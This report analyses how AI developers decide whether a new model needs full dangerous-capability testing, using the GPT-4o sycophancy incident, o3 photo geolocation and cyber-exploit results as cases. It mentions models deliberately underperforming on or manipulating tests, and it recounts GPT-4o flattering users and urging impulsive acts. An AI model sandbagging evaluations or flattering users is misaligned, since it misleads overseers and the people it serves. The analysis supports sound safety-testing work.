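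Both statements can be true, because the policy allows Anthropic to act on a doubling that it observes or expects. Zinner makes a good case for counting expectations. Benchmark scores show progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would decide too late. Comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1 could not have produced this result either, because it measures the gap between two models, whereas the threshold concerns how quickly such gaps are opening and will open next.

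However, forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than scores. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence Anthropic would not let it communicate. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law gives a company strong reasons not to mislead investors, so a prospectus is a serious place to make such a statement, but people who follow AI safety would not normally look there.

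The wording also leaves unclear what the determination triggers. External review is guaranteed only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold, but it did not place Mythos 5.2 above it. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any model that triggers the review. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications and would publish more.

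Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had reached the same conclusion earlier. She wrote that, from her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already. Mowshowitz objected to the decision about Mythos 5.2 so strongly that he headed that part of his commentary "We Are Being Gaslit Here". He had no such complaint about the card's other decisions. He agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for novel biological weapons and tentatively agreed that the risk from misalignment was still low.

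This fits Mowshowitz's general view that such judgements rest on impressions and that most of them turn out well. On biology, he worried that nobody had said what result would have changed the answer. In one exercise, graders estimated how long people without the model would have needed to match plans made with it. The estimate was 15 working days for Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, although no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that this modest improvement had taken the model past the threshold, but he was not convinced that the same method would give warning before a model crossed it.

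## How can the comparison miss a capability?

A comparison misses a new ability if nobody tests for it, an average hides it, or the tests are too easy or too narrow to reveal it. The usual defence of comparisons is that AI models' abilities tend to improve together, so a general score should give enough warning of a dangerous skill. Studies partly support this, since one common factor accounts for between half and nine tenths of the variation in benchmark scores, but that still leaves room for a large jump in one field. However, in the best-known surprises of 2025 and 2026, something other than the comparison usually failed.

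### Averages and missing domains

Suppose Tern 4.2 has had its full assessment and become the reference model. The Tern company now compares its models in five domains with equal weight, and it requires full testing if the average rises by five points. The next model has these scores:

| Domain | Tern 4.2 | New model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Chemistry | 60 | 60 | 0 |
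| Cyberattack | 53 | 73 | 20 |
| AI research | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| Persuasion | 46 | 46 | 0 |
| Average | 56 | 60 | 4 |

The 20-point jump in the cyberattack score raises the average by only four points, so the company releases the model without full testing. A separate ten-point margin for each domain would have triggered full testing.

With n equally weighted domains and a margin of M points, a model's score in a single domain can rise by almost n × M points without triggering the rule. For the Tern company, n × M is 25 points. If the company made its testing more thorough by adding five domains, a rise of almost 50 points could fail to trigger the rule.

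Separate margins for each domain make false alarms more likely, because scores vary by chance and every extra domain is another opportunity for one. Suppose the new model is no better than the old one, and random error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of five points. A given domain then has about a 2% chance of showing a gain of ten points or more. The chance that at least one domain does so is 11% with five domains and 37% with twenty. The five-domain average would show a gain of five points or more only about 1% of the time. A developer can deal with most of these false alarms by rerunning the flagged test, which takes far less work than a full assessment.

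Neither rule helps with an ability that isn't on the list. If the new model were also 30 points better at working out where a photograph was taken, but the company did not test for that, the table would look the same. Amazon's automated tests, for example, did not cover the radiological attacks that Nova 2.0 Lite helped people plan.

### Tests that cannot show the gain

A domain on the list can still have tests that are too easy. Cybench is a set of hacking challenges taken from competitions. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 35 of them, ten times each, and the model solved them all every time, so an even better model could not score higher.

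A gain can also look small on biology tests where scores are already close to the maximum. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and 0.91 on Anthropic's two long virology tasks, and Mythos Preview scored only slightly higher, at 0.81 and 0.94. Anthropic also ran a trial in which biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, had 16 hours to write a plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any of which would have made the work fail. Plans written with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 of these errors, and plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3.

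The newer model led to a third fewer fatal errors, a much larger improvement than the automated scores showed. But the groups were small, with ten and twelve people, and the best plan in each had two fatal errors. The newer model therefore improved the average result but not the best one, and no plan was complete.

Poor elicitation can also hide a gain. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even if they could handle a million. It reran the tests on Opus 4.6, and its earlier decisions did not change. Staff also found that the Cybench grader had marked some successful attempts as failures. An error that affects only one of the two models distorts the gap between them.

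The comparison can also miss a capability if it allows too little computing for each attempt. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview kept doing better at cyber tasks as they allowed more computing, up to the limit they used, so they treated their results as a lower bound on its ability.

A sensible change to a test can alter the gap between two models. In one of Anthropic's tests, models receive a set of flaws in the Firefox browser and try to write an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to make a program do something it should not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better after staff removed the two flaws that were easiest to exploit. They suspected that the model had recognised those two as promising and spent its effort on them, but lacked the skill to finish the exploits. A developer that used only the first version of the test would have underestimated Sonnet 4.6.

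A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that AI systems may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing.

### New tools and combined skills

Some gains in capability come from tools added after release, such as a web browser or memory. A comparison made before developers add these tools misses those gains.

A model can also become dangerous when several skills it uses together each improve slightly. Suppose a cyberattack takes 32 steps, and a model succeeds at each step 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing the attack is 0.95³², or 19%. If its success rate per step rises to 98%, that chance rises to 52%. A test of single steps would show a gain of only three points, below both of the margins in the Tern example, even though the model had become almost three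 times as likely to complete the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) has a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that one version of Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. If every step has the same, independent chance of success, that chance rose from about 96% to 98%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since each version had only ten attempts. But a developer that had compared only the earlier version with its older models might have underestimated the version its partners received.

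Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of the AI Security Institute's expert-level tasks. The institute cautioned that such tasks test skills in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps. Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) shared this concern. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, they wrote that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and join them into a complete chain.

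### Models that trail overall but lead in one field

When a developer finds that a new model is weaker overall than one it has already assessed, it may skip some tests, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.8. Skipping tests is risky if the new model is unusually good at something dangerous.

Small models are sometimes unusually good at particular tasks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of o3, was among the best models on several biology benchmarks. It scored 45.1% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols and 42.7% on questions about scientific papers. Models trained to reason at length also often did better on protocol tasks than standard versions with similar general ability, a difference that a screen based on general ability would have missed.

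The most extreme case would be a small system trained for one purpose on carefully chosen data. It might do badly at mathematics, law and general knowledge, and use too little compute to count as a frontier model under any law. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that regulators should test directly whether a system can do dangerous tasks, such as writing a working exploit for a program with known flaws. Such tests would detect the ability in a small specialised system as well as in a frontier model.

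### Do abilities rise together?

The best argument for a general score is that models that are good at some tasks tend to be good at almost all of them. If that holds for dangerous skills too, a developer doesn't need a separate test for each one. Researchers examine this with principal components analysis, where the first component works like a measure of general ability.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90%, but had complete results for only 19 models on five benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found 71% for models tuned for conversation and 78% for models without that tuning.

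The lowest estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, where the first component captured only about half the variation. That analysis used newer benchmarks, from 2023 onwards, and estimated many missing scores. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found a single general factor and another that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such conflicts to researchers applying the method to sets of tests that do not meet the method's requirements.

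A separate analysis by Epoch AI measured the rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs in different fields. So a model's rank in coding can be predicted almost as well from its rank in mathematics as from another coding test. This is good evidence in defence of the comparison, but a correlation of 0.68 leaves more than half of the variation in rank unexplained.

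These figures also overstate how well a general score works as a screen. They come from models released over several years, and a model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations. But a developer usually compares two models released a few months apart.

General ability can explain much less of the variation in a particular field when the models being compared have similar general ability. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of eight points across a sample of old and new models, and each model's skill in one field differs from its general ability by a random amount with a standard deviation of three points. General ability then explains 64 / (64 + 9), or 88%, of the variation in that field. Among models from the same half-year, general ability might have a standard deviation of only two points.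 It would then explain 4 / (4 + 9), or 31%, even though these models are just as likely to have an unusual strength.

Krakauer's results fit this pattern, although he explains them differently. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards. He links the fall to the arrival of models specialised for reasoning, but four models are too few to establish the decline or its cause. In his full sample, which was also small, the correlation between a coding test and a hard general-knowledge test was only 0.04.

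Epoch AI also found a second component after removing general ability, though it was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at using computers to complete tasks and relatively poor at vision and the hardest mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

Epoch AI described two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and a developer that raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because companies work on all of them at once. The benchmark results look much the same either way. The difference is critical for a screen because a dangerous skill can get far ahead of the general score in a contingent world, whenever a company puts a lot of work into one field, but not in a deep one. Epoch AI saw the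 Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents without getting exceptional mathematics as a by-product.

An unusual test that developers had not prepared their models for could tell the two apart. Haznitrama and colleagues did something close to this with three tests that psychologists use on people. The results correlated with those on ordinary benchmarks, but the tests also measured something distinct. In a memory game with hidden tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw only pictures and 0.989 when it also had the same information in words. Many general benchmarks consist only of text, so they would provide little evidence of such a weakness or of its sudden disappearance.

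On dangerous knowledge, Ren and colleagues found that the risk of misuse for weapons rose with general ability. So a large gain in a general score is a good reason to test a model for dangerous skills. A small gain is a much weaker reason to skip those tests, because the correlation only holds for typical models and the developer needs to know whether this one is an exception.

### Photograph locations and o3

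OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days users were sharing its guesses about where photographs had been taken. According to TechSpot, they gave it restaurant menus and selfies and asked it to pretend it was playing GeoGuessr, a game in which players identify places from street images. A stalker could use the same method to find someone's home from a picture on social media.

Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, had to switch off ChatGPT's memory when he asked o3 to guess where photos were taken, because otherwise the model used details from his earlier conversations. *28th April 2025* (Willison, 2025) summarises a more thorough test by Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the game's top division. Over five rounds, o3 narrowly beat Patterson on total score, although it made the better guess in only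 two. Patterson also planted false coordinates in the image files, and o3 noticed that they did not match the scene.

Reports disagreed about how new o3's ability to locate photographs was. heise online's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely* said earlier models could also do this, but o3 examined parts of an image more closely and used what it found in web searches. TechCrunch found that o3 was not much better at it than the older GPT-4o, according to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*. If TechCrunch was right, even a comparison that included photographs might have shown only a small gain.

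This was therefore not a failure of the comparison between models. OpenAI's framework covered o3 as a frontier model regardless, and locating photographs was not one of the catastrophic risks that OpenAI tracked. OpenAI's announcement of the model's new image skills did not mention the ability, although someone there may have tried it. The case fits two of the mechanisms, a domain missing from the list and a gain from tools, but the model's full safety assessment could have missed the ability as easily as an initial screen.

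### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, appeared in 2025. It tests the ability to solve practical problems that arise in a virology laboratory, a much narrower skill than a general biology exam covers. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

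Expert virologists scored an average of 0.221 on Anthropic's questions. Anthropic had set that average as its sign of notable ability, and both Opus 4.6 (0.483) and Mythos Preview (0.574) scored far above it. The test could no longer show that either model was below the experts' average, but it could still show which model was better.

These scores do not show that the models can give anyone a virologist's skills, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models.

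A narrow test can greatly change how far apart two models appear. Amazon's Nova Premier scored twice as high as Nova 1.0 Pro on virology troubleshooting, but about the same on multiple-choice biology questions.

Developers can also lose information by running only part of a test. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives results only for the questions that need no images, which leaves out 172 of the 279 questions in the version of the test it describes. A model may do very differently on the questions with images, as GPT-5's scores in the memory game suggest.

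There is no documented case of a comparison missing a model's skill in virology. But however carefully developers set their margins, they could not include this skill in a comparison until somebody had built a test of it.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout began on 24 April, and OpenAI had started withdrawing the update by 28 April. The company explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

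OpenAI had compared the update with the model it replaced. It ran its usual automated tests, which generally had good results, and gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly wrong. None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company were studying related problems. OpenAI relied on the favourable results from the automated tests and the user trial rather than on the expert testers' impressions.

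Several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. A developer that approves changes one at a time because each makes little difference can miss a combined effect like this.

The comparison that failed in this case measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. It did not measure dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's checks for catastrophic risks would not have helped, because sycophancy is a trait rather than a skill, and because the company ran those checks only on models that might be at the frontier.

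A general capability index would not have helped either, because it would hardly move after an update that changed a model's manner but left its abilities much the same. This is true even though more capable models tended to be more sycophantic among those that Ren and colleagues tested, with a correlation of about 0.67. OpenAI has since concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", and has promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative.

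### Mythos Preview and cyberattacks

When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, it considered four risks under its policy: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned models and automated research. It concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, but it did not offer the model to the general public because the model could, on its own, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that this decision "does not stem from" its policy's requirements.

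Anthropic found the ability because it tested for it anyway. On CyberGym, where a model has to reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, Mythos Preview scored 0.83 and Opus 4.6 scored 0.67. The gap was wider when the models had to turn flaws into attacks. In earlier work on Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. In Anthropic's later test, Opus 4.6 could use only one of the flaws, and unreliably, while Mythos Preview could use four. In tests by outside partners, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of their private simulated networks from start to finish, although it failed on another that represented industrial equipment.

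It is debatable how exceptional the model was. Epoch AI reported that sceptics pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks.

The comparison worked for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic found significantly more capable than Opus 4.6 and well above the earlier trend on its general index. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for security work, and that its skill there grew out of better coding, reasoning and autonomy. The general score rose along with this dangerous skill, which supports the idea that abilities rise together. But Anthropic could not have learned from the score that cyberattacks were the field to worry about.

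The list of risks left out cyberattacks. The decision to restrict the model depended on extra tests and on the judgement of the people who read the results. Anthropic writes in version 3.4 that the policy "is not designed to be comprehensive" and that separate documents cover further legal requirements.

The three areas in version 3.4's trigger still don't include cyberattacks. A model that made a similar leap in cyber abilities but improved little elsewhere might not count as significantly more capable, and the policy would then require no analysis before the next Risk Report. Anthropic has continued to run cyber tests. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reported that the model had the strongest cyber abilities of any it had released and was well ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber tests.

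## When is screening better than fully testing every model?

Screening makes most sense when the last fully tested model was far below every dangerous threshold, the developer can still tighten safeguards after release, and testers use the time saved to test stronger models. It is hard to justify near a threshold, because the harm from one missed danger could be thousands of times the cost of the test. Automated tests are cheap enough to run on every model, so developers only need to decide which models get the tests that require people.

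### What the tests cost

An automated test of a leading model usually costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars at list prices. In April 2025, Cybench, the set of hacking challenges, cost an estimated $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $2 on DeepSeek-R1, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025). *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that overall benchmarking costs were rising even though the price of running models was falling, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer.

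More recent figures are higher. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work on natural hazards, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that testing nine models on nine AI agent benchmarks cost about $40,000, an average of about $4,400 per model.

Tests with people cost far more. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up and run, according to a post by one of its organisers, published by METR (2026). Two leading biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to create, according to the same post. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but models now beat most benchmarks within months, so for each year it remains useful, a benchmark may not cost much less than a trial.

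Harder cyber tests are also expensive to build. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said a client had asked for a benchmark made of serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the exploit market, so twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million.

The Frontier Model Forum estimated in 2025 that developers could compare a new model with an old one within days. Tests for the skills an attacker needs took from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if early results were worrying.

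### The case for screening

In a post for METR, the organiser says the main barrier to running more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially people who are good at operations. Time is also short. Four new frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so no team could run a trial of that kind for every release.

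Screening can also improve the remaining tests. Suppose a team has 48 working weeks a year and its company releases twelve models in that time. The team can spend four weeks on each model, or screen out eight and spend twelve weeks on each of the other four. Only the second plan allows time for an eight-week trial. Anthropic gave up its three-month testing schedule partly because it had led to rushed work.

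Some tests would also not change the developer's decision. Anthropic says it may leave out human trials for a model that does not advance its capability frontier, because the results would be unlikely to alter its risk assessment. This is a good reason if it is true of the model, since a test is useful only if its result could change a decision. The Frontier Model Forum similarly doubts that simulating an attack with every model would be feasible or even informative, and suggests periodic studies that developers can apply to representative models.

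### The case against

Developers often run the cheap tests regardless of how a new model compares with earlier ones. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. It also published evaluation results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it judged less capable than Claude Opus 5.5 on most of its tests. In such cases the developer saves money only by leaving out expert red-teaming and human trials, so the savings come from the models it knows least about.

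Claude Opus 5 shows how much the comparison between models can affect testing. In July 2026, Anthropic ran only automated tests for biological risks and did no dedicated red-teaming for chemical weapons because it judged Claude Mythos 5 to be the stronger model. But Opus 5 scored 0.59 on virology questions with images, against 0.56 for Mythos 5. It also matched or beat Mythos 5 at predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble.

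To show that Mythos 5 was still stronger, Anthropic cited a small experiment in which a model had 24 hours to plan and run a protein-design project. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt. On its second, it got stuck checking its own work and delivered none. The results are relevant, but they come from three runs, and a user might fix the problem with better instructions.

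Mythos 5 was also a risky reference model, because Anthropic had found it hard to decide whether it had reached the threshold for novel weapons. The comparison affected safeguards as well as tests. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same biological protections as Opus 4.8, apparently without the extra filters on advanced research that it had added to Fable 5.

Screening also may not give stronger models more testing time. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Testers often share one connection with a usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in that time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluations less rigorous. If a company screens out most of its models but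 still gives testers only three days with the rest, it saves money without improving any test.

### A rule for deciding

The choice depends on three quantities:

- q is the chance that a model below the margin has nonetheless crossed a dangerous threshold.
- H is the expected harm if the developer misses this.
- c is the cost of full testing, including any delay.

Skipping the test saves c but carries an expected loss of q × H. A developer should therefore skip full testing only if

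q × H < c

Suppose the test costs $2 million and the expected harm is $10 billion. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that q must be below 1 in 5,000. Both figures are illustrative, and the limit changes in proportion to them:

| Cost of testing | Expected harm of a miss | Skip the test only if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $1 billion | 1 in 500 |
| $2 million | $10 billion | 1 in 5,000 |
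| $2 million | $100 billion | 1 in 50,000 |
| $50 million | $10 billion | 1 in 200 |

The last row could describe a company that loses $48 million in sales while it waits for the results. For a popular model, the delay may cost much more than the test.

The rule assumes that full testing would find the danger and that the developer would then prevent the harm. If testing would find only half of the dangerous models, it is worth half as much, and the limit in the second row becomes 1 in 2,500. If the model's existing filters would prevent nine tenths of the harm, H falls to $1 billion and the limit is 1 in 500. Anthropic similarly says that once the necessary protections are in place, it matters less whether a model has crossed the threshold.

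H is also lower if the developer can correct a mistake. The organiser's post for METR argues that a few months of higher risk may be tolerable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can strengthen its safeguards if a later trial shows a problem. It cannot do this once people have downloaded the weights.

A company may also weigh these quantities differently from the public. If it expects to bear only 1% of the $10 billion in harm, it would lose $100 million, so skipping the test looks worthwhile to the company whenever q is below 1 in 50. This limit is a hundred times higher than the one that counts everyone's losses. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may choose to test too many models rather than too few, because missing a danger is worse than running an extra test, but a company that bears little of the harm has less reason to do so.

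### Why a clean record is not enough

If a developer screened out 20 models, fully tested them all anyway, and found no dangerous ones, that would be only weak evidence that q is below 1 in 5,000.

If each screened-out model has a chance q of being dangerous, the chance of finding no dangerous models among 20 is (1 − q)²⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 14%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answer. After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 15% for 20 models.

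The true rate may be far lower than 15%, but the record isn't enough to establish that. With q at 15%, skipping a $2 million test would make sense only if a miss would cause less than about $13 million of harm. A more optimistic method does not help much. If we start by treating every value of q as equally likely, we would estimate it at 1 in 22 after these results.

To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 5,000, the developer would need 15,000 fully tested models with no misses. At ten models a year, this would take 1,500 years. Actual records cover far fewer than 20 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fairly thorough tests after falling below Anthropic's margin, but Claude Opus 4.1 had only automated ones.

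The calculation also assumes that q is constant and that the full tests are always right. In practice, q rises as models approach a threshold, so a clean record from 2024 is weak evidence about the safety of a model released in 2026. Full tests can also miss dangers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI models, although pictures of an experiment might have helped the models find mistakes. The organiser warns in a post for METR that such trials may underestimate what people could do once they learn to use a model well.

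### What could support a lower figure

The best evidence is usually how far the reference model is below the threshold. Suppose a dangerous skill improves by an average of four points from one release to the next, with a standard deviation of five points. If the reference model is ten points below the threshold, the new model has about a 12% chance of reaching it. If it is 22 points below, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. Both estimates depend on gains following a bell curve, and a few dozen past releases are too few to show how often very large jumps occur.

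A full test of a stronger model is also good evidence about a weaker one, as long as the stronger model is better at every dangerous skill and was well below the thresholds. Both conditions were doubtful in the case of Opus 5.

Passing several independent checks can lower the estimated chance that a model is dangerous much further than passing any one of them. Suppose q is 15% after the comparison, and the model then passes three more checks, each of which misses one dangerous model in ten but never flags a safe one. If the checks fail independently, the chance that the model is dangerous drops to about 1 in 5,700. But a shared problem, such as poor prompting or deliberate underperformance by the model, could make all three checks fail together.

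A developer could also test the screen itself. Staff could train copies of an older model to be unusually good at one harmless laboratory skill, then check whether the screen flags them. If it flagged all 300 of 300 copies, the rule of three would put its miss rate for such jumps at no more than about 1%. At $4,400 per copy, the automated tests would cost $1.3 million, less than the laboratory trial. The weakness is that an artificial jump may be easier to detect than a natural one.

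### Comparing the repairs

Developers could keep screening models but reduce the risk of a miss. The table compares five ways to do this for a company that screens out ten models a year. Full testing costs $2 million per model, so testing all ten would cost $20 million. All costs are rough estimates.

| Repair | What it could catch | What it could still miss | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger for any single domain | A jump hidden by an average | Anything outside the listed domains | About $50,000 |
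| A wider set of cheap tests | Jumps outside the usual list of threats | Skills that appear only when people use the model | Up to $900,000 |
| A full test every six months | Small gains that add up, and gains from new tools | Harm done between tests | $4 million |
| Full tests of a random fifth of the models | A screen that often fails | Most individual misses | $4 million |
| Published reasons for each exemption | A poor choice of reference model or tests | Errors in unpublished data | A few days' work per model |

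A rule that triggers full testing when any single domain shows a large enough gain costs little if staff rerun that domain's test before acting on the result. The Tern company has five domains and ten-point margins. If it ran a full test only when the same domain showed the gain twice, false alarms would fall from 11% of unimproved models to about 0.25%, at an average cost of $5,000 per release. A real gain of 20 points would still pass both checks about 95% of the time, but a real gain of exactly ten points would pass only a quarter of the time, so the company might prefer to average the two results.

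A wider set of cheap tests could include 30 benchmarks at about $3,000 each, or $90,000 per model. The Frontier Model Forum notes that broad knowledge tests can detect jumps in capability that specialised ones miss. A good set would also contain many narrow tests, including some for skills that nobody yet regards as dangerous. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) recommends reserving costly safety tests for models that pass a general capability threshold or will be used in high-risk fields.

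**A full test every six months** would limit how long a danger could go unnoticed. The organiser's post for METR proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year, outside the release schedule, and using benchmarks for the models that come out in between. One trial could cover several models, since most costs are fixed. But each model needs its own group of participants, and the groups in the original trial were already too small for a precise answer.

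**Random full tests** of exempted models would help show how well the screen works. The company should choose the models after it has made its exemption decisions, so that nobody can prepare for the check. At two tests a year, it would have 20 results after ten years. If one in ten exemptions were wrong, those tests would have an 88% chance of finding at least one. If one in a hundred were wrong, the chance would be 18%. Random tests can therefore expose a bad screen but can't prove that one is good enough. Several companies with similar screens could pool their results to learn faster.

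Publishing the reasons for a screening decision would let outsiders object before the next full test. Developers should name the reference model and give the scores in every domain, including those where the new model did better. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic named the reference model but left out the effective-compute figure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more generally that nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgement.

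A penalty for wrong exemptions would give companies another reason to be careful. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one but doesn't specify what it should be. The penalty would support a rule that developers test any substantially more capable model for a fixed period, starting at ten days, before using it internally for anything except safety testing. If the penalty were $1 billion and developers were certain to pay it after a miss, skipping a $2 million test would be worthwhile only if q were below about 1 in 500. But few misses would be discovered without further testing, so the penalty would work best alongside random full tests.
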